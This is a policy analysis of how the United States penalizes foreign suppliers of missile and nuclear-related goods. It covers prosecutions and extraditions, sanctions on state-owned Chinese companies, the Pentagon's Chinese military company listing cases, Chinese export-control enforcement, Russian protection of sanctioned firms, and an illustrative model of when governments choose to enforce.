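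The study's main warning is that enforcement abroad "is not an unlimited resource". Arnold and Salisbury argue that foreign governments will share less information and grant fewer extraditions if they see American charges as political. They recommend relying on formal legal cooperation, updating old treaties, and passing a standalone criminal law that foreign courts would recognize more easily than emergency powers. In a companion article, *Going it Alone* (2019), they also claim that American enforcement gives other states less incentive to carry out resolution 1540.

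The warning about extradition is well supported, since the Iranian cases show how readily governments treat these requests as political. The claim about resolution 1540 is weaker. The Belfer study cites research on 30 countries that found a government's capacity explains much of whether it adopts export controls. If so, resentment of American prosecutors may matter less than a shortage of trained officials. Chinese protests are not strong evidence for the claim either, because China objected to American listings in much the same terms.

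American prosecutors use charges sparingly. They often decline to indict someone abroad because extradition and conviction are unlikely, and because withdrawing an indictment is much harder than obtaining one. WorldECR (2025), a trade journal, reports that BIS brought 15 criminal cases in 2024 through a task force on sensitive technology. Other agencies also bring cases, but by comparison, Timofeev's count of secondary sanctions over trade with Russia averages more than 300 companies a year.

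### Charges as bargaining chips

A government can release prisoners or drop charges in exchange for something it wants more. In January 2016 the United States released seven Iranian prisoners and dropped charges against 14 other people, most of them abroad and beyond its reach. One of the released prisoners had run a network that bought American microelectronics for surface-to-air missiles. The Obama administration said the aim was to free Americans held in Iran. Critics linked the exchange to the nuclear agreement, which took effect that month.

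As part of the exchange, Washington dropped the charges against Jamili, who had bought the transducers for Iran's nuclear program, but Cheng, his Chinese middleman, still received a nine-year sentence later that month. Iran had bargained for its own people, and Cheng's lawyers complained that the deal had left him caught in the middle. Suppliers could conclude from this that the length of a sentence depends partly on how much their government wants them back.

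A charge can become a bargaining chip even if prosecutors did not intend it. In December 2018 the United States asked Canada to extradite Meng Wanzhou, a top executive at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, on accusations that she had violated sanctions on Iran. Trade talks between Washington and Beijing were tense, and Chinese officials accused the United States of using her to apply pressure. Arnold and Salisbury, writing two months later, thought the timing was more likely a coincidence arising from an investigation already under way. But after the exchange with Iran, Beijing had reason to think that American charges were negotiable.

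Trading charges away is sometimes reasonable. The 14 dropped cases were unlikely to reach trial, and giving them up may have helped free Americans. But such trades make later extraditions harder, because a foreign judge who believes that Washington will trade a suspect has less reason to hand him over.

### Whether prosecution avoids the choice

Supporters of prosecution can argue that it avoids the choice between penalizing a company and penalizing its government. The trader who sold the accelerometers would get a trial, which a UN listing does not provide, and could contest the evidence there. His employees and state A's other exporters would keep working.

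The usual objection that the home state decides whether charged suppliers can be brought to trial is right about those who stay at home but wrong about those who travel. It was true of Li while he was in China, and of Boushvash once Beijing had instructed Hong Kong, but not of Dindar, whom Panama handed over, or of Sun, whom the FBI caught in a trap. When suppliers travel, the decision passes to a third state, which their government can still threaten, as Britain feared Iran would.

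Since 1989 the Justice Department has held that the FBI may arrest a suspect abroad without the host state's consent, even if the arrest breaks international law. American courts can try a suspect brought back this way. Such arrests are rare and need the attorney general's approval. An arrest in China over graphite would cause a far worse crisis than a country-wide license requirement.

Home states can also prosecute their own suppliers, which would give the United States most of what it wants from a charge. If China jailed Li for his exports, the American case may have helped by documenting them, even though no American court will ever hear it. If China jailed him for bribery or tax fraud, the American case may have been irrelevant. Any Chinese charge sheet would show the grounds, and it would also help to know whether American officials had raised his name in the months before.

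To learn how charges affect suppliers in general, researchers would need a full list of the people abroad whom the United States has charged. The Justice Department's published summaries cover only select cases (U.S. Justice Department, 2017). The list would need to record where each suspect was when charged, whether he traveled afterward, which governments refused to hand him over, and when his associates last shipped anything. Researchers could then compare charged suppliers with similar ones whom OFAC had only listed. If both groups kept selling for equally long, a charge would add little to a listing unless it led to an arrest. If charged suppliers traveled less and lost customers, the charges would be doing some good even without a trial.

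## Can a state-owned company be punished without punishing the state?

Li Fangwei's family owned his business, so the penalties on it cost the Chinese government almost nothing. Many sellers of weapons parts have closer ties to their governments. A missile factory may belong to a ministry, and a private manufacturer may receive state grants. Whether a penalty on such a company also punishes its government depends mostly on who decided to make the sale and who will cover the company's losses.

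### From government laboratory to independent trader

The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission is at one end of the scale because it is part of the government. The United States put it on the Entity List in 1998, after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The commission cannot leave the weapons program unless the government ends the program, so the listing could only make its work harder. Lincy (2021) told a US congressional commission in *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"* that China has since agreed to build five more power reactors in Pakistan, with the atomic energy commission as its main partner there. International inspectors monitor those reactors, but Lincy argues that the reactors free Pakistan to use more of its uninspected facilities for weapons. Lincy directs the Wisconsin Project, the group that wanted Washington to press the Emirates in 2007.

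A listed state body can also keep buying through other companies. In 2014 the United States penalized Pakistan's Advanced Engineering Research Organization for smuggling American technology for missiles and drones. In October 2024, BIS listed nine more companies as the organization's front companies and agents (Zhou 2024, *US Sanctions Chinese, Pakistani Companies Over Military Links*).

Khan Research Laboratories, which received the Chinese ring magnets in the mid-1990s, was a main center of Pakistan's weapons program. It was named after A. Q. Khan, who was later exposed for shipping centrifuge parts to Libya. International law holds a state responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their orders, provided they act in an official capacity. Pakistan would therefore be responsible for such sales if Khan used his position at the laboratory to make them, but only for failing to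 stop him if he was trading privately. A foreign government that needs Pakistan's help has a reason to accept that he was trading privately, and to penalize the laboratory but not the Pakistani government.

CPMIEC, a state-owned exporter, sells missiles abroad for other Chinese state companies, and in the early 1990s it transferred M-11 ballistic missiles to Pakistan. It has its own managers and customers, so a penalty can hurt it without touching the rest of the government. But a company does not sell nuclear-capable missiles to a neighboring country without official consent, so the managers who suffer the penalty may not be the people who approved the sale.

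DJI, the Chinese drone maker, is a private company that sells to governments, businesses and hobbyists around the world. A Chinese planning agency has recognized it as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, a status that brings cash grants and tax breaks. Such state support gives officials some influence over a company, but does not show that they chose its customers.

Li's company, LIMMT, was an independent trader. As far as the public evidence shows, Beijing did no more than let his sales continue.

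### When the law treats a government as one seller

US missile sanctions law normally penalizes the "person" who made a forbidden transfer, usually a company. But for countries with non-market economies, "person" also covers the government's own work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft.

Suppose a government owns ten instrument factories, and the United States bans imports from one of them for selling accelerometers. The government can export through a second factory and make up the first one's losses. Treating all ten as a single seller prevents this, but it also penalizes nine factories that had no part in the sale, along with the American companies that buy from them.

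In the early 1990s the United States twice penalized Great Wall and other Chinese aerospace organizations over missile transfers to Pakistan, and twice waived the penalty after Beijing made a promise. The government's promise ended the companies' penalty, as in the conditional designs described earlier. State ownership made this simpler because the government that had to change its policy owned the companies, so they did not have to lobby for the change.

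China's promises had some value. Lincy dates the end of major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles to a series of commitments that China began making in the mid-1990s. By then Pakistan already had its M-11s, and China was trying to improve its image on nonproliferation, so the penalties were probably only one reason the transfers ended.

Washington later enforced the wide definition where it had little to lose, such as by blocking satellite exports to China after 2001. In the NORINCO case, the administration waived the definition, which would have stopped about 120 times as many imports as a ban on NORINCO alone. A rule that penalizes a whole government is hard to use against a major trading partner, even when the reasoning behind it is sound.

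A more recent round of sanctions was much narrower. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes missile sanctions on the First Academy of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the Fourth Academy of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, and Poly Technologies. The State Department banned imports of their products, refused them new licenses for American arms and certain other controlled goods, and excluded them from US government contracts. The penalties also covered their sub-units and successors, so changing names would not have avoided them. The law firm mentions no penalty on the two parent corporations, which could presumably still export through other academies.

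These penalties also have the weakness that made INKSNA ineffective against many repeat offenders. A missile design academy is unlikely to depend on American customers, and the Chinese government could cover any losses. Great Wall was more vulnerable because it needed things Beijing could not supply, such as American bank accounts and export licenses for its customers' satellites. A state-owned company can therefore be punished separately from its government if it has foreign business that the government cannot replace.

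### Did the trade stop or move?

Poly Technologies had been selling missiles long before that penalty. A state investment company and the Chinese military set it up in 1984, and in 1988 it negotiated the sale of 36 DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia. China's own DF-3s carried nuclear warheads and had a range of more than 1,500 miles, but the Saudi version was reportedly modified for conventional warheads. The deal also included Chinese military personnel to train the Saudis and maintain the missiles, as well as help building two bases.

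State-directed companies led China's nuclear and missile exports in those years. According to Lincy, the trade since the mid-1990s has come mainly from "nominally private companies and individuals" selling dual-use goods. She calls the government's response passive at best, because it neither prevents these exports nor punishes the exporters. Bowen and colleagues also found that small private firms had become the main suppliers. The six Chinese companies that BIS listed in October 2024 fit this pattern, since none was one of the big state arms exporters. BIS accused three of them of buying or trying to buy American goods for Iran's weapons programs, and a fourth of selling to a suspected supplier of an Iranian procurement network.

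Supporters of company-level penalties can call this a success. No private dealer could sell Saudi Arabia 36 ballistic missiles and the crews to maintain them. Lincy reports that Chinese state companies have also stopped supplying nuclear material, or the equipment to produce it, to countries that do not accept international inspections. A country that must buy graphite and sensors one shipment at a time still has to design, build and test its own missile, which takes years and often fails.

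Others, who prefer to pressure governments, think the trade has moved to other sellers. Iran still builds missiles with Chinese materials, but it now buys them from traders who have less to lose abroad than Great Wall did and are easier to replace. The shift to private traders also helps Beijing diplomatically. Washington could complain to the Chinese government about the ring magnets because a state company had sold them, even though Chinese leaders said they had not known about the sale. When a private trader sells graphite, Washington can usually accuse Beijing only of failing to stop him, which is a weaker charge.

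Both sides are partly right, because one is talking about complete missiles and the other about parts. Only companies under government control can supply complete missiles, and China's pledges seem to have stopped most of those sales. The pledges did much less to stop sales of parts, which many kinds of company can supply.

Displacement strictly means that private dealers took over sales that state companies had given up under pressure. The timing cannot prove this, because private business was expanding throughout the Chinese economy in the same years, and private exporters of metals and electronics would have appeared anyway. Pakistan and Iran were also increasingly making their own missiles, so they needed materials more than finished weapons.

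Chinese state companies have not left the missile trade entirely. Using trade data, the Wisconsin Project found that Wuhan Sanjiang, a subsidiary of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, shipped defense-related items in 2014 to Pakistan's National Development Complex, which develops the Shaheen missiles. In 2017 it sent parts suited to missile transporters and launchers to another body linked to Pakistan's weapons work. State companies also export armed drones at or near the size that the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts most tightly. Saudi Arabia reportedly received a newer Chinese ballistic missile in 2007, though that transfer is unconfirmed.

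Seized goods could help show whether private dealers were selling for state companies. If the dealers' shipments often contained products from state factories, the state companies had probably just found new sales agents. If most of the goods came from private factories, the dealers were running a separate trade, and further penalties on state exporters would do little to reduce it.

### Proving a link to the state

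A penalty based on a company's ties to its government needs a test for those ties. The clearest recent arguments about such a test concern the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defense law. A listed company cannot contract with the Pentagon or receive certain federal funds, and from 2027 the Pentagon will also be barred from buying its products through third parties. The list does not freeze assets, and it covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, so it could not include a trader in state A with no American business.

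Congress has gradually loosened the test for listing companies as linked to China's military, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). A 1998 law mainly targeted companies that the Chinese military owned or controlled, and later versions added companies tied to government ministries. Since December 2024, a company has qualified if it is "affiliated with" the military or one of several state bodies, which the law defines as being "in close formal or informal association" with them. A company can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor", for example by contributing to China's defense industry while knowingly receiving government help through military planning programs. Fortune (2026) counts 188 companies on the list, compared with 20 under an earlier law.

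In June 2026 the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers and earns about 70 percent of its revenue from American customers. It explained the listing in one sentence, saying that China's state-assets regulator indirectly owned WuXi and that WuXi was indirectly affiliated with the military and with the agency that oversees defense science.

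The Pentagon's ownership claim rested on a misread percentage, and the court called the claim "flat-out wrong". An investment fund run by a state aircraft maker had 5.32 percent of its money in WuXi shares, but Pentagon officials believed the fund owned 5.32 percent of WuXi. The fund had $4 million and WuXi was worth $16 billion, so the fund owned only about 0.001 percent of the company, which is roughly the stake WuXi calculated.

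The judge was no more persuaded by the affiliation claims. The Pentagon said WuXi had carried out drug studies in partnership with state-supervised universities and a military hospital. But the document it cited listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory, and global drug companies had applied for and received most of the approvals. The document also named the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital linked to one of those universities. The judge observed that, by the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan could count as a Chinese military company too. On August 7 the court ordered the Pentagon not to enforce the listing while the case continues.

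The court did not decide how much state ownership is enough. It noted that another judge, in DJI's case, had required "some level of control," not just shares. OFAC's 50 percent rule, by contrast, depends on ownership, not control.

The DJI case shows how broadly a test based on state funding can apply. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that DJI knowingly received help through China's military planning system. The evidence was a news article describing the benefits of DJI's technology center status. DJI objected that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell have the same status, and the court replied that the record did not show whether those companies were comparable.

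If state help alone were enough, the Pentagon could consider all 1,636 technology centers for the list. Its case therefore also depended on its finding that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation for that finding, and the appeals court rejected the lower court's conclusion that the public record supported the finding. DJI remains on the list, and in June the Pentagon gave new reasons for including it.

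Four days after the DJI ruling, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. Government lawyers had warned that a company with advance notice could move assets into new companies or hide its ownership. That concern seems reasonable for small or secretive firms, since OMM's ships changed owners within months of a UN listing. But Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, was publicly traded and already on the Pentagon's list, and the Pentagon had not explained how notice would help it evade anything. The court left room to delay notice if officials can show a specific danger.

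Listing companies for their state ties can also hurt private companies more than state ones. In the weeks after WuXi was listed, customers paused or canceled work, and one supplier suspended shipments. A state missile academy has few such customers to lose. The penalty is therefore likely to do the most damage to companies that depend on foreign business, whose links to the government are also often the hardest to prove.

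Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, is also fighting its listing, but no court has yet decided whether its links to the state are close enough to justify the listing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, the Pentagon cited Alibaba's affiliation with the industry ministry and its indirect affiliation with the state-assets regulator. Alibaba denies any military ties.

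On October 26, 2026, Alibaba won a preliminary injunction in a California federal court on a narrower issue (*Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). A separate law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed Chinese company, and Alibaba had lost dozens of lobbyists because of it. Judge Eumi Lee found that Alibaba was likely to succeed in arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. She declined to suspend the listing itself before reviewing the Pentagon's evidence (*Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*, Fakti.bg). The ruling protects only Alibaba, and the lobbying ban still applies to other listed companies (*Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW's CMC Lobbying Ban*, The Legal 500, 2026).

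The next stage may depend on the meaning of "indirectly affiliated". The court in WuXi's case doubted that the law covers indirect affiliation, but it did not rule on the question, and its view does not bind a judge in California. Ties to the industry ministry raise a similar problem, because if ordinary dealings with a regulator counted as close association, few large Chinese technology companies would stay off the list.

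The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List without answering these questions. In November 2026 it listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, citing a significant risk that the company was or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that the notice described no specific violation by Apex, and Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted any chips. The department needed reasonable cause to believe that Apex posed a risk, but it did not need to show that Alibaba had any tie to the Chinese state.

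## Do home governments tighten controls or protect their companies?

When Washington penalizes a foreign company, the company's government can enforce its own export controls, look away, or shield the company from the penalty. Penalties on a company achieve much more when the home government adds its own, and penalties on the government are meant to make it do so.

### What a government weighs

If the government of state A looks away from the accelerometer sales, foreign penalties cost its firms *F*, and it counts a share *s* of that loss as its own. It also risks a state-level penalty costing *P*, with a chance *p* that the other state carries it out. If it enforces, it avoids both losses but pays *C* for inspectors, courts and political trouble at home. It also gives up *G*, its gain from the trade, which can include good relations with the buyer as well as money. It should therefore prefer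 enforcing to looking away when

*s* × *F* + *p* × *P* > *C* + *G*

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Trading hub | Large power | Poor transit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' losses (*F*) | 200 | 500 | 5 |
| Share the government counts (*s*) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| State-level penalty (*P*) | 5,000 | 20,000 | 300 |
| Chance of that penalty (*p*) | 20% | 1% | 10% |
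| Cost of enforcing (*C*) | 50 | 200 | 60 |
| Gain from the trade (*G*) | 300 | 600 | 10 |
| *s* × *F* + *p* × *P* | 1,100 | 350 | 31 |
| *C* + *G* | 350 | 800 | 70 |

The hub enforces, and would do so even if nobody penalized its companies, because the threat to its trade alone amounts to an expected loss of $1 billion. The large power does not enforce because it thinks a penalty very unlikely, even though the penalty would be four times the hub's. It would enforce if the probability of the penalty, *p*, rose above 3.25 percent, or if its firms' losses quadrupled to $2 billion.

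The poor transit state also ignores the trade, although it gains almost nothing from it, because it cannot afford enforcement. It would enforce if donors paid $50 million of the cost. A threat could have the same effect only if the state thought a penalty was at least 23 percent likely.

The calculation assumes that U.S. penalties stop once the home government enforces its controls. If Washington keeps penalizing companies that their own government has already punished, *F* is no longer a reason for that government to enforce.

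Shielding lets a government keep the trade and reduce the harm to its firms. Suppose the large power can prevent $400 million of its firms' losses by spending $60 million on legal protection and new banking channels. It counts 30 percent of the $400 million as its own, so the shield is worth $120 million to it, twice what it costs. It would then give in only if *p* rose above 3.55 percent.

Paying the firms $400 million in cash would make no sense on these numbers, because the government values what it would save at only $120 million. Cash compensation is worthwhile only if the government values a firm's survival at more than the firm's losses, meaning *s* is above 100 percent. A state might value its only missile factory that highly, but it is unlikely to value a metals trader that much.

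### Fines in China

China rewrote its export controls between 1998 and 2002, and in 2002 it replaced unpublished directives with a full set of published regulations and control lists. *From Proliferator to Model Citizen* (Lieggi 2010) uses official announcements and interviews with Chinese officials to examine whether the government then enforced the new rules.

Between 2006 and 2008 the Ministry of Commerce described three cases, all involving private companies. Jilin Tumen Chemical had tried to export ten tons of sodium cyanide, which can be used to make chemical weapons, probably to North Korea. Shanghai Smart Chemical had tried to ship two tons of potassium bifluoride, which can be used to make the nerve agent sarin, and officials suspected it was going to Iran. Both companies had labeled their cargo as a chemical that needed no license. The third company, Zibo Chemet, had exported chemical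 processing equipment without a license, also probably to Iran.

The fines were small. Jilin Tumen's was about $6,250, and when the company did not pay in full, the authorities seized the property certificates for the homes of those responsible. Customs investigators fined Shanghai Smart about $1,500. The Commerce Ministry thought the violation flagrant enough to bring its own case, which took a year, and the company lost its right to export sensitive goods for two years. Zibo's fine, about $60,000, was the largest that China had made public. In Lieggi's judgment, an export ban can do far more damage than a fine to a company that depends on foreign sales.

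Lieggi counts four American penalties on Zibo for trade with Iran, while the State Department's list shows five when variants of the company's name are combined. Zibo made the unlicensed shipment in late 2007 or early 2008, about when the last of those penalties expired. After the Chinese investigation, it began working with the ministry on a compliance program, which apparently persuaded officials not to ban its exports. That is more of a response than the American penalties had produced, but a company facing a possible export ban has a strong reason to look cooperative, and Lieggi's account ends too soon to show whether Zibo stopped selling to Iran.

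American officials supplied the tips in all three cases. The Foreign Ministry passed them to the Commerce Ministry, and to customs when there was still time to stop the goods. Washington had earlier complained that China used such tips inconsistently. A tip reduces *C*, because finding a mislabeled drum of chemicals in a busy port is the expensive part of enforcement. China's licensing office had only eight to ten people and had not grown since 2004. But in July 2009 Chinese customs, apparently without foreign help, found about 65 kilograms of vanadium, a metal used to harden steel, hidden in fruit boxes bound for North Korea.

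Chinese officials told Lieggi that five to 20 cases were open at any time, and that courts had sent two people to prison for eight or nine years. They had not published the prison cases, so outsiders could not check them. They also kept quiet about careless violations, to avoid exposing Chinese companies to American sanctions, and about cases involving Iran, because Beijing did not want to appear to discriminate against a longstanding partner. American penalties may therefore have made Chinese enforcement harder to see. Secrecy also makes enforcement much less effective, because exporters cannot learn from prison sentences they never hear about.

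It is unclear how much of the change came from American pressure. The Bush administration announced three rounds of sanctions on Chinese companies early in 2002, before the new regulations appeared, but China had started rewriting its rules in 1998. Lieggi gives weight to American pressure, especially in the 1990s, but also to Beijing's wish for a good international reputation and its growing view that the spread of these weapons endangered China. In the model, the last two reduce *G*, and a government whose *G* has fallen may tighten its controls without a new threat.

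Lieggi found that China appeared unable or unwilling to control large, politically connected state companies. NORINCO had built a compliance program that American officials praised in 2008, but other state companies had avoided building one. A government can therefore enforce controls on some companies while protecting others. Beijing lost little by fining a chemical dealer in Shanghai, but a missile exporter had allies in the ministries and made sales that served foreign policy.

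### Exports to countries under sanctions

Lieggi's cases come from one country. Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, looked for the same response worldwide by studying what other countries have sold since the Cold War to states under American sanctions. He matched dual-use goods to the standard product codes that customs services use to measure how much of them each country sold to each other country. He combined these figures with data on American sanctions programs and yearly counts of the names on OFAC's blocking list.

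Peterson counted sanctions as relevant if they marked the target as a violator of international norms and signaled that selling it dual-use goods would undermine American policy. Other countries exported fewer dual-use goods to targets under such sanctions, even though the sanctions were formally between the United States and the target.

Peterson proposes two explanations for the fall in exports. Leaders may enforce export controls more strictly because they fear American displeasure, or companies may decide on their own that the sales have become too risky. Either would reduce exports, so the fall alone cannot show that any government tightened its controls. The trade figures also depend on what exporters declare. Two of the three Chinese shipments were mislabeled, and customs would have recorded them as harmless chemicals if they had left port. Some of the measured fall could therefore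 come from an increase in false labeling.

Other research supports the explanation based on companies. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (2024) finds that from 2003 to 2015, trade between other countries and the targets of American sanctions fell significantly when the United States penalized sanctions violators, even if the violator came from neither trading country. A fine on a French bank does not change Malaysian export law, but it can make a Malaysian exporter or its bank more cautious. The study covers trade in general, so it offers less evidence about weapons parts than Peterson's does.

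Allies may be an exception. Zeng and Peterson (2025), in *Alliances, state preferences, and trade networks*, note that earlier research found allies more likely than other states to undermine American sanctions. In the model, one reason is that an ally may doubt that Washington would punish it.

### Russia's strategic companies

The best measurements of shielding come from Russia after its annexation of Crimea in 2014. Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, model a company whose costs rise because sanctions cut off some of its foreign supplies. Its government can contract to buy its products and threaten to nationalize it if it refuses the terms. If the government needs the products badly enough to carry out that threat, it can take the company's profits but must also cover the company's losses, so the government pays for the sanctions. A company whose products matter less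 to the government bears its own losses.

To test this, Ahn and Ludema matched American and EU sanctions lists from March 2014 to December 2016 with company accounts. They compared 545 companies that were on the lists or tied to people on them, and 2,392 subsidiaries, with about 78,000 other companies in the same countries and industries. Comparing companies within an industry helps separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the fall in oil prices, which hurt the whole Russian economy at the same time.

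On average, a sanctioned company lost about a quarter of its revenue, half of its assets and a third of its employees relative to its peers. The Russian government had published lists of 374 companies in all that it considered important to national security, the economy or the financial system, and 40 of these were under sanctions. The 40 lost no revenue on average and were no more likely to close, but their assets still fell by about a third and their workforce by about a fifth.

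With only 40 such companies, the estimate is imprecise, and the protection could have made up for anywhere from almost none of the lost revenue to nearly twice the loss. Other evidence also suggests that the government protected sanctioned companies, however. A month after the first sanctions, it gave Bank Rossiya, which was on the American list, the sole contract to handle payments in Russia's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. VTB, a large bank under sanctions, asked the state for $5.4 billion to cover its losses.

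State ownership made no measurable difference once Ahn and Ludema accounted for whether a company was on Moscow's lists. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a government protects the companies it needs, whoever owns them. DJI or a private chip maker could therefore receive as much protection as a state-owned missile academy.

Ahn and Ludema estimate that making up the lost revenue cost the Russian government $13 billion or more. They argue that this can suit the sanctioning country, because a government that shields a company bears the penalty itself, and this cost is certain, unlike that of a threatened tariff. Former senior American officials told them that Washington had deliberately chosen companies that Moscow could and would protect. Ahn was working at the State Department, so he had some reason to see the outcome as intended. The paper also concedes that the sanctions had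 not achieved their aim of restoring Ukraine's territory, including Crimea.

Russia is an imperfect guide to how suppliers' home governments behave, because the sanctions targeted Russia's own conduct. Moscow was protecting banks and arms makers it needed to carry out its policy. Beijing had much less reason to rescue a metals trader such as Li Fangwei.

### China's countermeasures

China has also passed laws to counter foreign sanctions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 covers people and organizations that help draft, approve or carry out sanctions on Chinese parties. The Foreign Ministry can freeze their assets in China, restrict their travel and forbid dealings with them.

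The ministry added two names in 2022, seven in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*. The ministry suspended measures against five of them after the October 2025 truce. The Commerce Ministry used other lists more in 2025, so the drop that year does not mean that China retreated. It put 76 companies on its Unreliable Entity List, up from three in 2024, and 82 on a separate list of parties that may not freely receive Chinese dual-use goods.

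Most of the names listed under the 2021 law are American defense companies that sell weapons to Taiwan. WilmerHale considers the effect largely symbolic, since these companies do almost no business in China. Beijing has also avoided listings that would hurt China. In December 2025 it listed "Boeing in St. Louis", where the company builds military aircraft, but not the parent company, which makes airliners.

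Such listings do not win back customers for the Chinese companies that Washington has penalized, so they do little to reduce *F*. They could reduce *p* if American officials came to expect retaliation for each new penalty. But Beijing issues them mainly in response to arms sales, so they are weak evidence that it protects exporters of weapons parts. Its rare earth controls, which led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule, protected Chinese companies far more effectively. The May 2026 order against complying with certain secondary sanctions also comes closer to protecting companies, because it could keep a penalized company's bank accounts open.

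### How likely is a state-level penalty?

Governments can judge *p* partly by how often Washington has penalized a state before. The threat that preceded the Emirates' 2007 export law came from a proposed rule that the Commerce Department never adopted. In 2010 Congress put the same idea into a law on Iran. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the director of national intelligence must report every year on governments that allow sensitive goods to pass through their territory to Iran. If the president determines that a government allows substantial diversion, he must designate the country a "Destination of Diversion Concern," the name used in the proposed rule.

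The criteria resemble those of the 2007 proposal. Within 45 days of the president's report to Congress, American exporters must be required to get a license to send the listed goods to that country, and the government will refuse applications by default. The president can delay the requirement for 12 months at a time if the country is improving its controls, intercepting goods for Iran and enforcing the UN resolutions. The United States must then offer the country help, which may include training officials. The designation ends once the president certifies that the controls are adequate.

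The design suits all three of the invented states. It threatens the hub's imports, offers the poor state help with *C*, and lets a president who does not want a fight with a large power postpone action. Yet by about the start of 2022 no president had designated any country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions*. The government had also announced no cuts under a 1996 law that requires the president to withhold aid from countries that arm or finance states on the American terrorism list. Congress withheld aid to Russia in the 1990s and early 2000s over its technical help to Iran, but little or no money was at stake because the aid generally did not go to the Russian government.

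Suppose the intelligence reports had named five countries a year for 11 years. With no designations in 55 chances, a statistician would put a named country's chance of designation below about 5 percent a year. The hypothetical hub needs a *p* of at least 5 percent to keep enforcing, so if it reasoned this way, it would be close to giving up enforcement.

That reasoning would overlook the selection effect that Miller found among states considering nuclear weapons, because governments that tighten their controls in time are never designated. The Congressional Research Service says that some countries, such as the Emirates, adopted or enforced stricter laws apparently to avoid designation. The Emirates' original statute predates the 2010 law by three years, so that law cannot explain it, but it may have encouraged later enforcement.

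The intelligence reports, which may be classified, could help answer this question. If they name the same governments year after year, and those governments neither improved their controls nor lost access to American goods, then *p* was low and the governments knew it. If most governments appear once or twice and are no longer named after tightening their controls, the threat was working.

Washington does sometimes carry out such penalties. BIS, for example, has extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips to more countries because of the risk of diversion. The chance of a penalty evidently depends on the goods, so a government that has seen no penalty over missile parts should not expect the same leniency over chips.

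The size of *P* can also change. *Sanction Spillover and Trade Diversification* (Davis and Ma, 2025) found that between 1990 and 2020, countries spread their trade over more partners when sanctions hit their existing ones. Within five years of a surge in sanctions, the median country had added several new trade links. It also found that after the American steel and aluminum tariffs of 2018, some exporters reduced the American share of their sales by 1.5 to 2 percent within a year without selling less overall. Countries with strong trade ties to the United States had little room to do the same.

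These changes are small, and the study measures trade in goods, while much American pressure works through the dollar. Still, each penalty on a government gives other governments a reason to depend less on the United States. The governments least able to reduce that dependence are the ones the United States can already influence.

### When to press the government instead of the company

In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask when a powerful country does better to threaten foreign companies than to threaten their government. Their main example is American pressure on a small European country to stop using Huawei equipment, which is worth more to each user when others use it too.

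Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country's airlines earn $60 million a year from American parts, and its phone companies earn $10 million from American equipment and $50 million from Huawei's. Huawei's equipment would be worth less to a phone company if all the others had dropped it, at a rate equal to $20 million a year for the whole industry. If Washington threatens to cut off any phone company that keeps Huawei's equipment, each company would lose its share of the $10 million by refusing and its share of at least $20 million by complying. Each therefore refuses, even if it expects the others to comply. If Washington instead threatens to cut off the whole country, the government complies, because it would lose $70 million in earnings from American goods by refusing and $50 million in earnings from Huawei's by complying.

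The result reverses if the airlines earn only $5 million from American parts and the phone companies earn $30 million from American equipment. Each phone company that expects the others to switch will then switch too, since its share of $30 million exceeds its share of $20 million. The government would refuse, because it would weigh the full $50 million against $35 million. Threatening companies works better here because no company considers how its own switch makes Huawei's equipment less useful to the others.

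Missile parts have no such network effect. When one trader stops selling accelerometers, the trade becomes more profitable for the others, so pressing companies one at a time loses its special advantage. But the mismatch in the first set of numbers is common. A two-person trading firm may have nothing to lose in America, while the airlines and satellite makers in the same country have a great deal. By threatening them all at once, Washington can make their government act against the trader, as it apparently did in the Emirates.

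Clayton and colleagues assume in their model that Washington will carry out its threat, so *p* is 100 percent, and that a government does nothing when Washington threatens its companies. They acknowledge that a fuller treatment would let the government prepare against such pressure. The second assumption leaves out responses such as Russia's bailouts and China's rare earth controls. The conclusion is most likely to hold for small, dependent states, where the other evidence for state-level penalties is also strongest.

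A direct test would need both kinds of penalty to fall on the same trade. Suppose a country's refiners buy oil from a state under sanctions. Washington first puts a tariff on all the country's exports to make its government stop the purchases. Two months later it imposes an asset freeze and secondary sanctions on the two largest companies selling the oil, and the refiners then buy less. The penalties on the companies may have caused the fall, but some of it could be a late response to the tariff, since oil cargoes can take weeks to order and deliver. The price discount on the oil may also have shrunk in those months, making it less attractive regardless of the penalties.

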